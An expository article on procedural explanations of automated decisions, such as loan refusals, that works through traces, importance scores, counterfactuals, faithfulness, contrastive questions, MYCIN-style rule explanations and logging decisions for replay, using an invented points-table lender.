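# Procedural explanations of AI decisions: reproducing the steps, highlighting the core elements and generating counterfactuals

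## What a procedural explanation describes

A procedural explanation of an AI decision describes how a system reached that decision. When a bank refuses a loan or an employer's software rejects a job application, the explanation describes, for the person affected or an auditor, which facts went into the system, what it did with them and what came out. It does not address whether the outcome was right. Lenders, employers and public bodies now leave many such decisions, wholly or partly, to models that have learned their rules from past cases, and European law entitles people to an explanation of some of these decisions. Researchers who build tools to produce such explanations call their field explainable AI, or XAI, a name that *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) traces to a 2016 call for research by DARPA, the American defence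 research agency. A procedural explanation can reproduce the steps the system took, identify the elements of the case that mattered most, or describe a change to the case that would have altered the outcome.

### The parts of an automated decision

The inputs are the facts the system has recorded about the case. The model is the rule or mathematical function that turns those inputs into a numerical score, and the threshold is the cut-off that turns the score into a decision. In Tajouri and colleagues' example of a credit system, a model trained on data about past borrowers takes an applicant's income, employment, debts and credit history and returns an estimated probability of default, between 0 and 1. The lender rejects the application if that probability exceeds a threshold *t*. The data on past borrowers do not determine *t*, so somebody has to choose it. An explanation that gives only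 the score leaves out that choice.

A procedural explanation describes the facts as the system has them on record, and a model can work perfectly on facts that are wrong. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. If the people entering them get 1% wrong, over half of the completed questionnaires will contain at least one error.

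Often an algorithm produces a score and a person makes the final decision. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, describe a bank where the algorithm "decides" the credit score and passes it as a recommendation to an employee, who then grants or refuses the credit. The employee's influence on the outcome varies. As Górski (2026) recounts in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, the EU's Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case, which concerned a German credit agency, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An explanation is therefore incomplete if it ends at the score when an employee went on to weigh other things, and misleading if it names the employee as the decider when she approved whatever the score implied.

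An invented lender, with a rule simple enough to check by hand, has most of these parts in miniature:

| Condition | Letter | Risk points |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the last 12 months | M | 20 |
| Debt payments exceed 40% of income | D | 15 |
| Under a year in the current job | J | 10 |
| M and D both hold | M and D | 25 more |

If each letter stands for 1 when its condition holds and for 0 when it does not, the model is

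score = 20M + 15D + 10J + 25MD

and the threshold is 40: the lender refuses at 40 points or more. The last term is what statisticians call an interaction. Its 25 points belong to the missed payment and the heavy debts jointly. One applicant meets all three conditions, scores 70 and receives a refusal.

### Explanation and justification

An applicant who learns that she scored 70 and that the lender refuses at 40 may well ask why the threshold is 40. If she wants to know who set it and when, she is still asking how the decision came about. If she wants to know why 40 is a reasonable threshold, she is asking for a justification.

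Tajouri and colleagues define explanation and justification by what each has to achieve. An explanation tells its recipient what happened in the decision process, "factually and historically", so that they understand it. A justification gives reasons for regarding the decision as legitimate, which the person affected could find reasonable even while disliking the result. In their loan example, the explanation is that the lender refused because the applicant's income is below the threshold required to cover the monthly instalments safely. The justification is that the refusal follows a credit policy designed to keep applicants from taking on financial risk they cannot bear. The word "safely" already adds a little justification to the explanation, which shows how easily the two are mixed. A strictly procedural explanation would say only that the income is below the threshold.

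The same material can serve as an explanation or as a justification. Tajouri and colleagues draw mainly on Jürgen Habermas's theory of action to distinguish four models: a technical one, based on the science behind the algorithm; a norm-oriented one, based on legal or moral standards; an expressive one, based on motives and values; and a communicative one, in which the two sides exchange arguments. Someone who uses the norm-oriented model to explain a system claims that its designers made a certain choice in order to comply with a certain norm, which is a historical claim and may be false. Someone who uses the model to justify the system argues that it complies, and can cite a norm that nobody had in mind when building it.

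That freedom makes justifications poor evidence of how a decision came about. The same authors imagine a company whose software rejects every job applicant living outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company says that it wants to support the local economy, but the address may serve as a proxy for excluding poorer or ethnic-minority applicants. Their case study of French university admissions includes a real example, taken from a book by Allouch and Espagnolo-Abadie. Regulations forbid universities to select master's candidates by grades, but a director of a law programme reports that they are selected by grades. The national platform then records a "satisfactory level" for the rejected candidate and an "excellent level" for those admitted, which gives the rejected student a reason without telling her how her application was decided.

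Scholars disagree about what makes a justification succeed. Henin and Le Métayer, whose earlier work also separated explanation from justification, tie justification to an external standard such as a law or an ethical rule. Tajouri and colleagues drop that requirement and ask whether argument can persuade the recipient. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats justification as a defense of using a model on everyone it might be applied to. That defense has an epistemic side (is the output reliable?) and a moral side (is the practice fair and legitimate?). On that view, the lender mainly has to defend scoring people by this table at all, rather than its refusal of one applicant. Whichever view is right, explanations and justifications need different checks, because a log of the computation can show that an explanation is false but can't settle whether a justification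 is good.

Some writers conclude that people need the justification for a decision. Górski borrows the contrast between the context of discovery and the context of justification from the philosophy of science, and points out that people expect a judge to give the facts, the legal provisions and an argument that connects them, not a report of which neurons fired during the deliberation. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue similarly that understanding why a decision is correct serves trust, procedural fairness and the ability to contest the decision better than openness about an algorithm's inner workings. They are probably right that a page of model weights helps few borrowers. But the company with the neighbourhood filter can also offer a respectable-sounding argument, and only an account of what its software did with the addresses would expose it.

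An explanation of a bad decision can be entirely true. Suppose that the missed payment on the applicant's file belongs to somebody else. It is still true that the lender's system counted it and arrived at 70. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, sets a standard for decision records that requires the record to state accurately how the decision was made and treats whether the decision was right as a separate question. Brandes adds that a record written later may be accurate, but that a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation.

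### Three kinds of procedural explanation

The most literal kind of procedural explanation reproduces the system's steps. It relies on a trace, which is an ordered record of what the system did on one case, and on replay, which means running the same system again on the recorded inputs to see whether it gives the same result. Kirat and colleagues distinguish three depths of explanation. A descriptive explanation lists every step, as a log file does, and mostly only programmers can read it. A logical explanation gives the reason for each step. An argumentative explanation gives the ultimate grounds of the output, which are always both the data and the procedure. For example, the result of a vote depends on both the ballots and how the rules compute a majority. They note that an argumentative explanation becomes difficult when the algorithm changes with every case it handles, or when it contains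 a component whose output nobody can connect to its input.

Most models in use are too large for anybody to follow step by step, so much of the field has turned to shorter explanations that highlight the core elements of the case. These give each input an importance score, a number for how much that input contributed to the output. The method measures contributions against a reference case, called the baseline. In an example from Tajouri and colleagues, the baseline is a risk of 0.4. An income of 900 euros a month adds 0.2, two recent defaults add 0.3 and a stable job subtracts 0.1, which brings the applicant's risk to 0.8 and leads to a refusal. Such scores show which inputs mattered but little about what the model does with them. Rudin shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog that look essentially the same, although one was made to display the evidence that it is a Siberian husky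 and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute.

A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the inputs that would have changed the decision, and includes only the changes needed. Górski gives the example of a rejected 55-year-old applicant who learns that he would have received the credit if he were 50 or younger. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed the approach for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), stress that it differs in kind from attempts to convey a system's internal logic, because it describes how the decision depended on facts outside the system. One can therefore produce such an explanation by trying different inputs and observing the outputs. It is still a procedural explanation, because it makes a claim about the system's behaviour that is true or false. But it need not be useful to the person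 who receives it. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) gives the example of a medical warning that the system would not have issued if the patient were not male, an explanation that may be true but that he cannot act on.

### Faithfulness

Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, imagines a job applicant, Nora, whom an algorithm has rejected. Nora wants a true explanation of the rejection, not just one that makes sense of it. How closely an explanation matches what the system did is usually called its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A letter from the lender telling its applicant that she holds too many credit cards would be plausible but unfaithful, because the points table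 has no such input.

Asking people whether an explanation seems good doesn't test whether it describes how the model reached its answer, and asking whether it helps them may not either. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would do better at their task, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answers.

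With a points table, one can compare the explanation with the rule. Nobody can directly observe how larger models reach their decisions, so researchers use proxies for faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers one of the clearer tests, in which an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict more accurately what the model will do on related inputs. The observer sees the model's answer, once with the explanation and once without, and each time predicts the model's output on a slightly altered question.

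The result of the test depends heavily on which related inputs the tester picks. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so the explanation "predicted to be arrested because she is black" could match the model's outputs fairly well across ordinary defendants and still be false about the computation. If the tester changes only the defendant's race, keeping age and record fixed, the prediction stays the same, which shows that the explanation is false.

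Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Because an explanation simplifies the model, it will not match the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and over which range of cases.

### One case or the whole system, built in or made afterwards

A local explanation concerns one decision, and a global explanation concerns the system's behaviour over all cases. The two can differ without either being wrong. Górski mentions a model that generally gives income half the weight, though credit history may have decided a particular case. For the invented lender, the points table is the global explanation, and applying it to the applicant with 70 points gives the local one. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) likewise observes that a readable model is itself a global explanation,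 and that following it through for one individual gives a local one.

There is less agreement about how far back a complete account should go. Kasirzadeh argues that facts about Nora's application are not the only reasons for her rejection. Because staff turnover is costly, the designers may have defined a good employee as one likely to stay long, and that choice, together with the training data, helped produce the result. The equivalent for the lender would be an account of why a missed payment takes off 20 points. That account is part of the rule's history, so a trace of a single application will not contain it.

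Explanations also differ in when they are made. Some models, such as a short table of points, are simple enough to serve as their own explanations. Others have to be explained afterwards (post hoc), often by fitting a simpler model to the behaviour of the complicated one. Rudin objects to relying on post hoc explanations when the stakes are high. An explanation that always agreed with the original model could replace it, she argues, but one that agrees 90% of the time is wrong for a tenth of the people who receive one, and nobody knows which tenth. People can also use post hoc explanations to deceive. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* cites work in which researchers hid a model's unfair decisions behind an approximation that looked fair.

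According to the same work, explanations from transparent models are guaranteed to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a component of language-processing networks. Researchers had read its weights as showing which words mattered, until later studies cast doubt on that reading. This caution seems right for networks but excessive for arithmetic on three yes-or-no facts. Even there, somebody should confirm that the lender's software applies the table that the lender shows to its customers.

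## Settling which question is being asked

Anyone who writes or judges an explanation first has to settle which question it should answer, because a faithful explanation can still answer a question that nobody asked. Suppose the applicant with 70 points asks why the lender refused her, and the lender correctly lists her three conditions and the points for each. If she wanted to know what kept her from getting the loan, the list is slightly misleading, because it includes 10 points for her new job, and she would still have been refused with 60.

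### The questions people ask

Brian Lim and Anind Dey collected questions from users of context-aware applications, programs that react to a person's surroundings, and sorted them into types that later researchers adopted. Five of the types apply directly to the loan. A *what* question is about the output, here a refusal at 70 points. A *why* question is about what led to that output, and a *why not* question about what prevented a different one. A *what if* question is about the outcome of a particular change. With two years in her job, for example, the applicant would have 60 points and still be refused. A *how to* question is about which changes would produce a particular outcome. For an approval, she needed a clean payment record or lower debts.

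Questions that matter in law make a shorter list. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, hold that an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced or determined the output. To do that, it has to answer at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
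- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

A factor can enter into a decision without deciding it. The lender counted the applicant's new job, which added 10 points, but the job made no difference to the refusal. This distinction matters most for information that has both proper and improper uses, such as race in college admissions. In such cases, one needs to know how the decision changes when the information changes, not only that the decision-maker had it. Comparing cases tests consistency. A bank may properly treat income as decisive, but people would have reason to distrust it if it relied on income to different degrees in apparently similar cases.

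In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) built a "question bank" by identifying the questions that each existing explanation method could answer. The bank has nine categories. Four concern the training data, the output, the system's performance and how the model works overall. The other five are why, why not, what if, "how to be that" (what would have produced a different result) and "how to still be this" (what could change without altering the result). They then interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM and extracted 170 questions that users had asked or might ask. The bank covered 124 of them. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 as specific to one product and used the rest to add new forms of question, such as how the system changes over time.

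Questions about why the system had produced a particular result came up for every product. Only three questions were about what would happen under different inputs. This may not reflect what people want, because few commercial products offered such explanations at the time, and the researchers suggest that demand could change once people know about them. The informants were also designers at a single company, speaking for their users, so the counts are weak evidence about what a refused borrower would ask. The designers' complaints are better evidence. One designer worked on a tool that forecast clothing sales, and a standard importance method attributed a poor forecast to the trousers' boot cut. She wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have sold, which she couldn't learn from the importance scores.

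The wording of a question can also hide its purpose. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, collected 54 questions from nine doctors and research nurses about a planned system for predicting events such as unplanned hospital admissions. One participant asked "Why this risk?" and added that she hoped for a reason she could address, acknowledge or use to make some change. A list of the main risk factors would answer her literal question, but it might consist of factors no clinician can change, such as the patient's age. The researchers therefore advise designers to also ask people why they are asking and what a good answer would look like.

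### "Why" usually means "why this rather than that"

Tim Miller's review of the social-science literature, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), gives a more general reason why a plain "why" question is hard to answer. People usually want to know why an event happened rather than something else they had expected, and rarely want all of its causes. The philosopher Peter Lipton calls the event the *fact* and the expected alternative the *foil*. People usually leave the foil unstated, so "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean "rather than leave it closed", "rather than the window" or "rather than let Michael do it".

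An answer that suits one foil can fail for another. In an example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a good answer if the alternative was to drink nothing. If the alternative was tea, it doesn't explain the choice, because thirst is just as good a reason to drink tea. Lipton's Difference Condition, quoted in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), requires the answer to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the missing foil. The answer can leave out whatever the two cases share, so it can be complete and still much shorter than a full causal account.

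The loan applicant could have several foils in mind.

**Approval.** Without the missed payment she would have scored 25, and without the heavy debts 30. Either score is below 40 and earns an approval. The right answer, which doesn't include her new job, is that she had both a missed payment and heavy debts, and that the absence of either one would have been enough for approval.

The applicant may be asking why she wasn't offered a smaller loan. The points table has no entry for the amount requested. If the lender applies the debt condition only to the debts she already has, she would score 70 for a loan of any size, and the amount played no part in the decision. If the lender also counts the instalments on the new loan, a smaller one might bring her payments down to 40% of her income or less, which would remove the debt condition and leave her with 30 points. The table doesn't show which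 debts the software counts, so the lender's staff need to know this before they can answer her. The software may also be able only to approve or refuse the amount requested, in which case no fact about her explains why she got no smaller offer. Miller gives a comic example of this, in which a user asks a program that classifies pictures of arthropods why it did not label an eight-legged animal an octopus, and the program replies that its function is only to classify arthropods.

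**A similar applicant who got the loan.** Her neighbour has also missed a payment and started a new job, but his debts are low, so he scores 30 and gets the loan. The missed payment was half of the right answer when the foil was approval, but it is a wrong answer here because both applicants missed one, and the difference between them is her debts. If she compares herself instead with a colleague who has heavy debts and a new job but a clean payment record (25 points, approved), the missed payment is the whole answer.

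**Her own application last year.** Suppose that last year she had heavy debts but met neither of the other conditions, so she scored 15 and got a loan. She has since missed a payment and changed jobs. The job change alone would have raised her score to 25, and the missed payment alone to 60, so the missed payment explains the reversal. This explanation holds only if the lender used the same table and threshold both times.

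According to Miller, most writers in this area think that every why-question has a foil. He also reports a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber, who recognise contrasts between outcomes, between objects and between times, but hold that some questions concern a plain fact. People who ask such questions, typically out of curiosity, want the whole causal chain. In automated decisions, a better example is probably an auditor who reconstructs how a case came to be refused before she suspects anything in particular. She has no alternative in mind, and a list of differences would leave gaps in her record.

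For everybody else, the practical problem is finding out which foil the person has in mind. A caseworker on the telephone can ask, but the writer of a standard letter has to guess, and the obvious guess for a refused applicant is approval. The writer can at least state that contrast in the letter, so that a reader who wanted to know why she was refused when her neighbour was approved can see that it doesn't answer her question.

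### Matching the question to the explanation

The 2021 study by Liao and colleagues includes a guide that pairs each type of question with techniques for answering it. The table below does something similar for the three kinds of procedural explanation. In the table, "she" is the applicant with 70 points. Most of the wrong answers are true statements about her case.

| Question | Who typically asks | What answers it | A wrong answer |
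|---|---|---|---|
| How did the system get from her file to a refusal? | Auditor | Reproducing the steps | "Mainly through her missed payment and her debts." This omits the threshold and the calculation. |
| Did the lender take her new job into account? | Court | Reproducing the steps | "No, she would have failed anyway." The job added 10 points. |
| Did her new job decide the case? | Court | A counterfactual that changes only the job | "Yes, it added 10 points." Without them she still fails. |
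| Which facts raised her score most? | Caseworker | Importance scores | "With lower debts she would have got the loan." This gives no weights. |
| Why did the lender refuse her rather than approve her? | Applicant | A counterfactual | "You have been in your job for under a year." |
| Why did her neighbour get the loan when she did not? | Applicant or auditor | Reproducing the steps for both files and comparing them | "You missed a payment." So did he. |
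| What if she had been in her job for two years? | Caseworker | Reproducing the steps on the altered file | "A new job costs 10 points." This omits the outcome. |
| Which inputs does the model rely on across all applicants? | Developer | Importance scores averaged over many cases | A counterfactual for one applicant |

The second column is only a rough guide. In their 2020 interviews, Liao and colleagues found that people's questions depended on their role, their reason for asking, the moment (first use of the system, or a result that looked wrong) and how much was at stake. For example, a caseworker surprised by a refusal may need the auditor's trace.

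Each question can also have more than one answer. The answers to "why" in the 2021 guide include the features that mattered most, a rule that guarantees the result, and similar cases with the same outcome. Similar cases can help specialists who already reason by analogy, but the reader still has to work out what the cases have in common and whether the model used it.

### Questions that none of the three answers

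Some questions sound like requests for a procedural explanation but need evidence from elsewhere.

*Is the rule fair?* A counterfactual can show that changing an applicant's race changes a lender's decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that concluding the lender used race wrongly requires comparing that effect with what ought to happen. That standard comes from law or ethics. If changing the applicant's race doesn't change the decision, the rule may still be unfair, because an input such as an address can serve as a proxy for race.

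*Why did the model learn this rule?* The user in Miller's arthropod example also asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs. The answer is that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labelled "spider". "Why does a missed payment lower the score by 20 points?" is also about a rule rather than a single case. As the philosopher Daniel Dennett noticed, a "why" question like this can mean "how come?", which is answered by the number's history, or "what for?", which is answered by somebody's purpose in choosing it. If software fitted the number to past loans, the number may have a history but no purpose beyond predicting defaults.

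*Are the recorded facts true?* Only the bank's records can show whether the missed payment is hers, but an explanation can identify which facts are worth checking. If the missed payment is an error, correcting it takes her from 70 to 25 points and gets her the loan, whereas correcting an error about her job changes nothing.

If the question is how often the system is wrong, the answer requires test results from many cases, because even a complete trace of one decision does not include an error rate.

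### How the UK regulator sorts explanations

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has a classification that makes room for most of these questions. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types:

- **Rationale:** the reasons that led to the decision, in non-technical language.
- **Responsibility:** who developed and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
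- **Data:** which data went into the decision, and how the system used them.
- **Fairness:** what the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated the individual equitably.
- **Safety and performance:** what it did to make the system accurate, reliable, secure and robust.
- **Impact:** how it considered the effects on the individual and on society.

Reproduced steps, importance scores and counterfactuals fall almost entirely under the rationale heading, with some overlap into data. An organisation that has produced all three has therefore covered perhaps two of the six headings.

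The ICO also divides each type of explanation into "process-based" and "outcome-based". A process-based explanation concerns governance, meaning how the organisation designed, tested and deployed its system, while an outcome-based explanation covers what happened in a particular decision. A procedural explanation of a loan refusal is therefore, despite its name, an outcome-based rationale explanation in the ICO's terms. The ICO also says the primary aim of explaining a decision is to justify the result to the person affected, whereas Tajouri and colleagues separate explaining a decision from justifying it. An organisation could follow the guidance in good faith and send a defence of its decision to an applicant who had asked how it was made.

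The ICO lets organisations use more than one method in a rationale explanation. The checklist in its *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* includes the importance of variables and their interactions, both for single cases and for the whole model, and counterfactual tools for exploring alternatives and recourse.

The ICO still publishes this guidance, but the law behind it has changed. According to a notice on the checklist page, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 received royal assent on 19 June 2025, and all its provisions affecting data protection law are now in force. The notice does not list which passages of the guidance the Act affects. The six types can still be used to sort questions, but anyone who relies on the guidance for legal duties should check those duties against the amended law.

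## Reproducing the steps of a rule-based or recorded decision

An auditor who wants to know how the lender's system got from the applicant's file to a refusal needs a trace of its steps, which is easy to produce if people can read those steps. For the lender's points table, which the credit industry calls a scorecard, the trace is the list of lines that applied, with the points for each. In a decision tree, which is a series of questions where each answer determines the next, the trace is the path from the first question to the decision. An expert system applies if-then rules written by specialists, and the conclusion of one rule can be a condition of another, so its trace is a chain of rules. Neural networks also have steps, but these consist of so much arithmetic that printing them out explains very little.

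### The trace of the loan decision

| Step | What the software did | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found a missed payment in the last 12 months | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | Found debt payments above 40% of income | 15 | 35 |
| 3 | Found under a year in the current job | 10 | 45 |
| 4 | Found both a missed payment and heavy debts | 25 | 70 |
| 5 | Compared 70 with the threshold of 40 | | Refuse |

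If this record is accurate, it shows how the software reached 70 and why that score led to a refusal. A reader can check the arithmetic and confirm that the new job counted. The record doesn't show whether the missed payment is hers or why it takes 20 points off her score.

A reader also can't tell from the trace which lines mattered. She would have been refused even without the new job, but the job seems to have decided the outcome because the running total passes 40 when its points are added at step 3. If the programmer had put the 25-point line third, the total would have gone 20, 35, 60, 70, and the job's points would have been added after the score had passed the threshold. The order of the additions doesn't affect the score, so the step at which the total crosses 40 depends on how somebody happened to lay out the table.

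The points for individual steps can also mislead. Step 1 adds 20 points for the missed payment, but without that payment the software would also have skipped step 4, and her score would have been 45 points lower. To find this out, the reader has to apply the table to an imaginary file, which goes beyond tracing this decision.

The same lender could have used a decision tree. Applicants without both a missed payment and heavy debts score at most 30, so two questions are enough to reproduce every decision: has the applicant missed a payment, and if so, do her debts exceed 40% of her income? If both answers are yes, she is refused. This path is shorter than the software's own steps and leaves out her job, which is irrelevant to the outcome. As an explanation, it would correctly show which applicants the lender refuses but not how the software reaches the decision, because the software also added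 10 points for her job. That difference would matter to an auditor checking whether a lender used a forbidden fact. Real trees can also include irrelevant steps. If a tree tested for a new job first, her job would come first in her path, even if both answers led to the same two questions.

### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

The model for explaining chains of rules was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. It worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that could conclude something about the organism's identity, then tried to establish each rule's conditions from further rules or by asking the doctor. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the record of this process, called a history tree. Each node contained a goal, together with the question put to the doctor or the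 rules tried, whether each rule succeeded and, if not, where it failed.

Doctors could move through this record with two commands, WHY and HOW. In one consultation, the fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. The program displayed the rule it was trying to apply. It had already established three properties of the organism, and if the infection did not come from the hospital, there would be strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belonged to a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY moved up a level, to the rule that used the family to identify the organism. The doctor could use HOW to move down a level and see how the program had established each property. For one property it cited another rule, and for a second it printed "You said so" and the number of the question.

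The record of failed rules let users ask about things that had not happened. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, reproduces a session in which the user asks whether the program considered steroids. The answer names the rule that could have used that fact and the condition that was already known to be false. The lender's log also needs to record failed rules. If the software records only the lines that added points, nobody can later tell whether it found a condition absent or never checked it.

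### The reasons missing from the rules

Almost all commercial expert-system products later adopted explanations of this kind, but Clancey had found their limits when he built GUIDON, a tutoring program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule forbade prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. The rule did not include this reason, since MYCIN could prescribe correctly without it, so a student who asked why could only be shown the rule again.

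A faithful trace of MYCIN's steps also mixed meaningful order with accidental order and gave students no way to tell them apart. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had typed them in. The order in which it took up hypotheses therefore often reflected no diagnostic strategy, though a student who saw it might reasonably look for one. In other places the order was strategic. Some rule writers had put general conditions before specific ones so that the program would establish meningitis before asking what type it was, but nothing in the rules marked that order as deliberate.

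Clancey doubts that the experts had reasoned through the missing steps and simply not written them down. Doctors who believed and followed a rule often couldn't explain why it was correct, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were evidently not reporting steps they had consciously taken. He adds that medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited that account, though it remains a good way to remember the rule. Looking back in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey calls such explanations design rationales, written after the fact, which help later readers interpret and improve a rule. He no longer regards them as objective proof that the rule is correct.

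Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, found a similar problem in a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one. The program's explanations, taken directly from its code and traces of its execution, were accurate but sometimes baffling. One trace showed that the program had added a thyroid condition to one list, removed it from another and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. The lists were bookkeeping that the computer needed but a doctor would never think about. The medically important event, a cut in the dose, appeared only as that number. The program also could not explain why it should cut the dose. Swartout compares it to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

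His remedy was to have a second program, XPLAIN, write the first one. XPLAIN broke a goal, such as administering digitalis safely, into smaller steps, using a store of medical facts and a separate store of general methods. It recorded each step it derived and the facts behind it. When the finished advisor requested a patient's potassium level and the doctor typed "why?", the system used that record to explain that low potassium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm, so the program reduces the dose when potassium is low.

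This is better than a reason invented afterwards, because the medical facts in the answer are the ones that produced the code. The reason can still be bad if the stored facts contain an error. The method also works only if the program was derived from stated reasons, which rarely happens now. If software set the lender's points by fitting them to past loans, there are no such reasons to record.

### Reconstructing the explanation for its reader

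Another weakness of MYCIN's answers, as Wallis and Shortliffe point out, was that they took no account of who was asking or what that person wanted to know. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, concluded that explanations that are little more than a trace suit the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it. They proposed treating explanation as a separate problem, with its own process that reconstructs an account for the reader instead of printing the system's steps.

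For the loan, a reconstructed explanation might read: "We refused your application because you have both a recent missed payment and heavy debts. With only one of these, we would have approved it." This is more useful to the applicant than the five-step trace, and no line of the trace corresponds to it. But because a separate process produces the explanation, it may not agree with the decision. Somebody has to check it, in this case by running the table again without each condition in turn.

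The check needs repeating whenever the rule changes. Swartout noticed this problem with canned text, meaning sentences written in advance and attached to parts of a program. Programmers can change the code without changing the sentences, or the reverse, so the two can stop matching. The same can happen with standard refusal letters. If the lender raised its threshold to 65, an applicant with 60 points would get the loan, and the paragraph above would be false for the applicant with 70, whose new job would now have made the difference. It is sensible to keep the trace for whoever has to check the decision and to test every version written for customers against it.

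### Recording a decision so that it can be replayed

A trace can be inaccurate if the software that recorded it is faulty. Replay checks the trace by running the decision again, but this works only if the lender planned for it, because most of what a replay needs will have changed by the time anyone complains.

| What to record | In the loan case | The risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | Payments, debts, income and job start date, as they stood on the day | The replay uses today's file, which may differ |
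| Preprocessing | The code that turns a start date into "under a year" and debts into a percentage | Another date or rounding rule switches a condition on or off |
| Model version | The points table in force that day | The replay applies a later table |
| Threshold | 40 | The score matches but the decision may not |
| Random seed | None, since the table leaves nothing to chance | A system that uses chance may choose differently |
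| Human overrides | Who changed the outcome, when, and the score they saw | An employee's decision looks like a software error |

Preprocessing is easy to overlook. An applicant whose debt payments come to 40.4% of her income meets the lender's condition, but if the software rounds to whole percentages first, she doesn't. If the log holds only the processed answer, "no", an auditor can't find the mistake. The model version needs an exact identifier, because a product name can cover many versions. Stoica, Song and colleagues (2017), in *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI*, wrote that organisations typically updated their models daily, and hourly at best. Some systems adjust themselves after every case, so replaying one of their decisions requires the model's state at that moment.

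A seed is a recorded starting number from which software can calculate all the "random" numbers it needs. The same seed always yields the same numbers. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) explains that programmers can redesign any program that makes random choices to calculate them from a seed. This is much easier than recording the whole environment in which the program ran.

To run the replay:

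1. Load the recorded model version and threshold into a copy of the software that has no access to live data.
2. Give it the inputs as received, and let it repeat the preprocessing.
3. Compare the results with the log in order: processed inputs, points, score, decision. Stop at the first difference.
4. Apply any recorded override last.

The size of a mismatch often points to its source. Suppose the replay gives the applicant 25 points instead of 70. The 45-point difference is exactly what the missed payment added, so the two runs must have treated that payment differently. Perhaps the lender has since corrected its records and the replay read the corrected file. If the replay gives 60, the 10-point difference comes from her job. The software may be counting her time in the job up to today's date instead of the date of the application, and she has since completed a year. The decision is still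 a refusal, so an auditor who compared only decisions would miss the fault. In a replay a few months later, the same fault could also put the missed payment outside the 12-month window and turn the refusal into an approval. If the replay produces 70 and a refusal but the lender's file records an approval, someone probably overrode the software, or the threshold was different that day.

A match shows that the recorded rule and inputs are enough to produce the recorded decision, but it is weaker evidence that they did produce it. Kroll and colleagues point out that logs are ordinary files, which people can rewrite to describe events that never took place. A lender that refused the applicant for some other reason could write a log that fits its points table, and the replay would still match. Organisations reduce this risk by restricting access to sensitive logs or sending them immediately to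 a separate system.

### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

If the lender replaced its points table with a language model, a replay could fail even if the lender had recorded everything in the table above. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same input should give the same output.

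In practice, the same input to a language model often produces different outputs. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a post by a company that sells code-editing models, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. The figure is second-hand, from a discussion of work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, but model providers acknowledge the problem too. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time. It provides a seed setting and a "system fingerprint" to help them track such changes, and both belong in the record of any decision made with its models.

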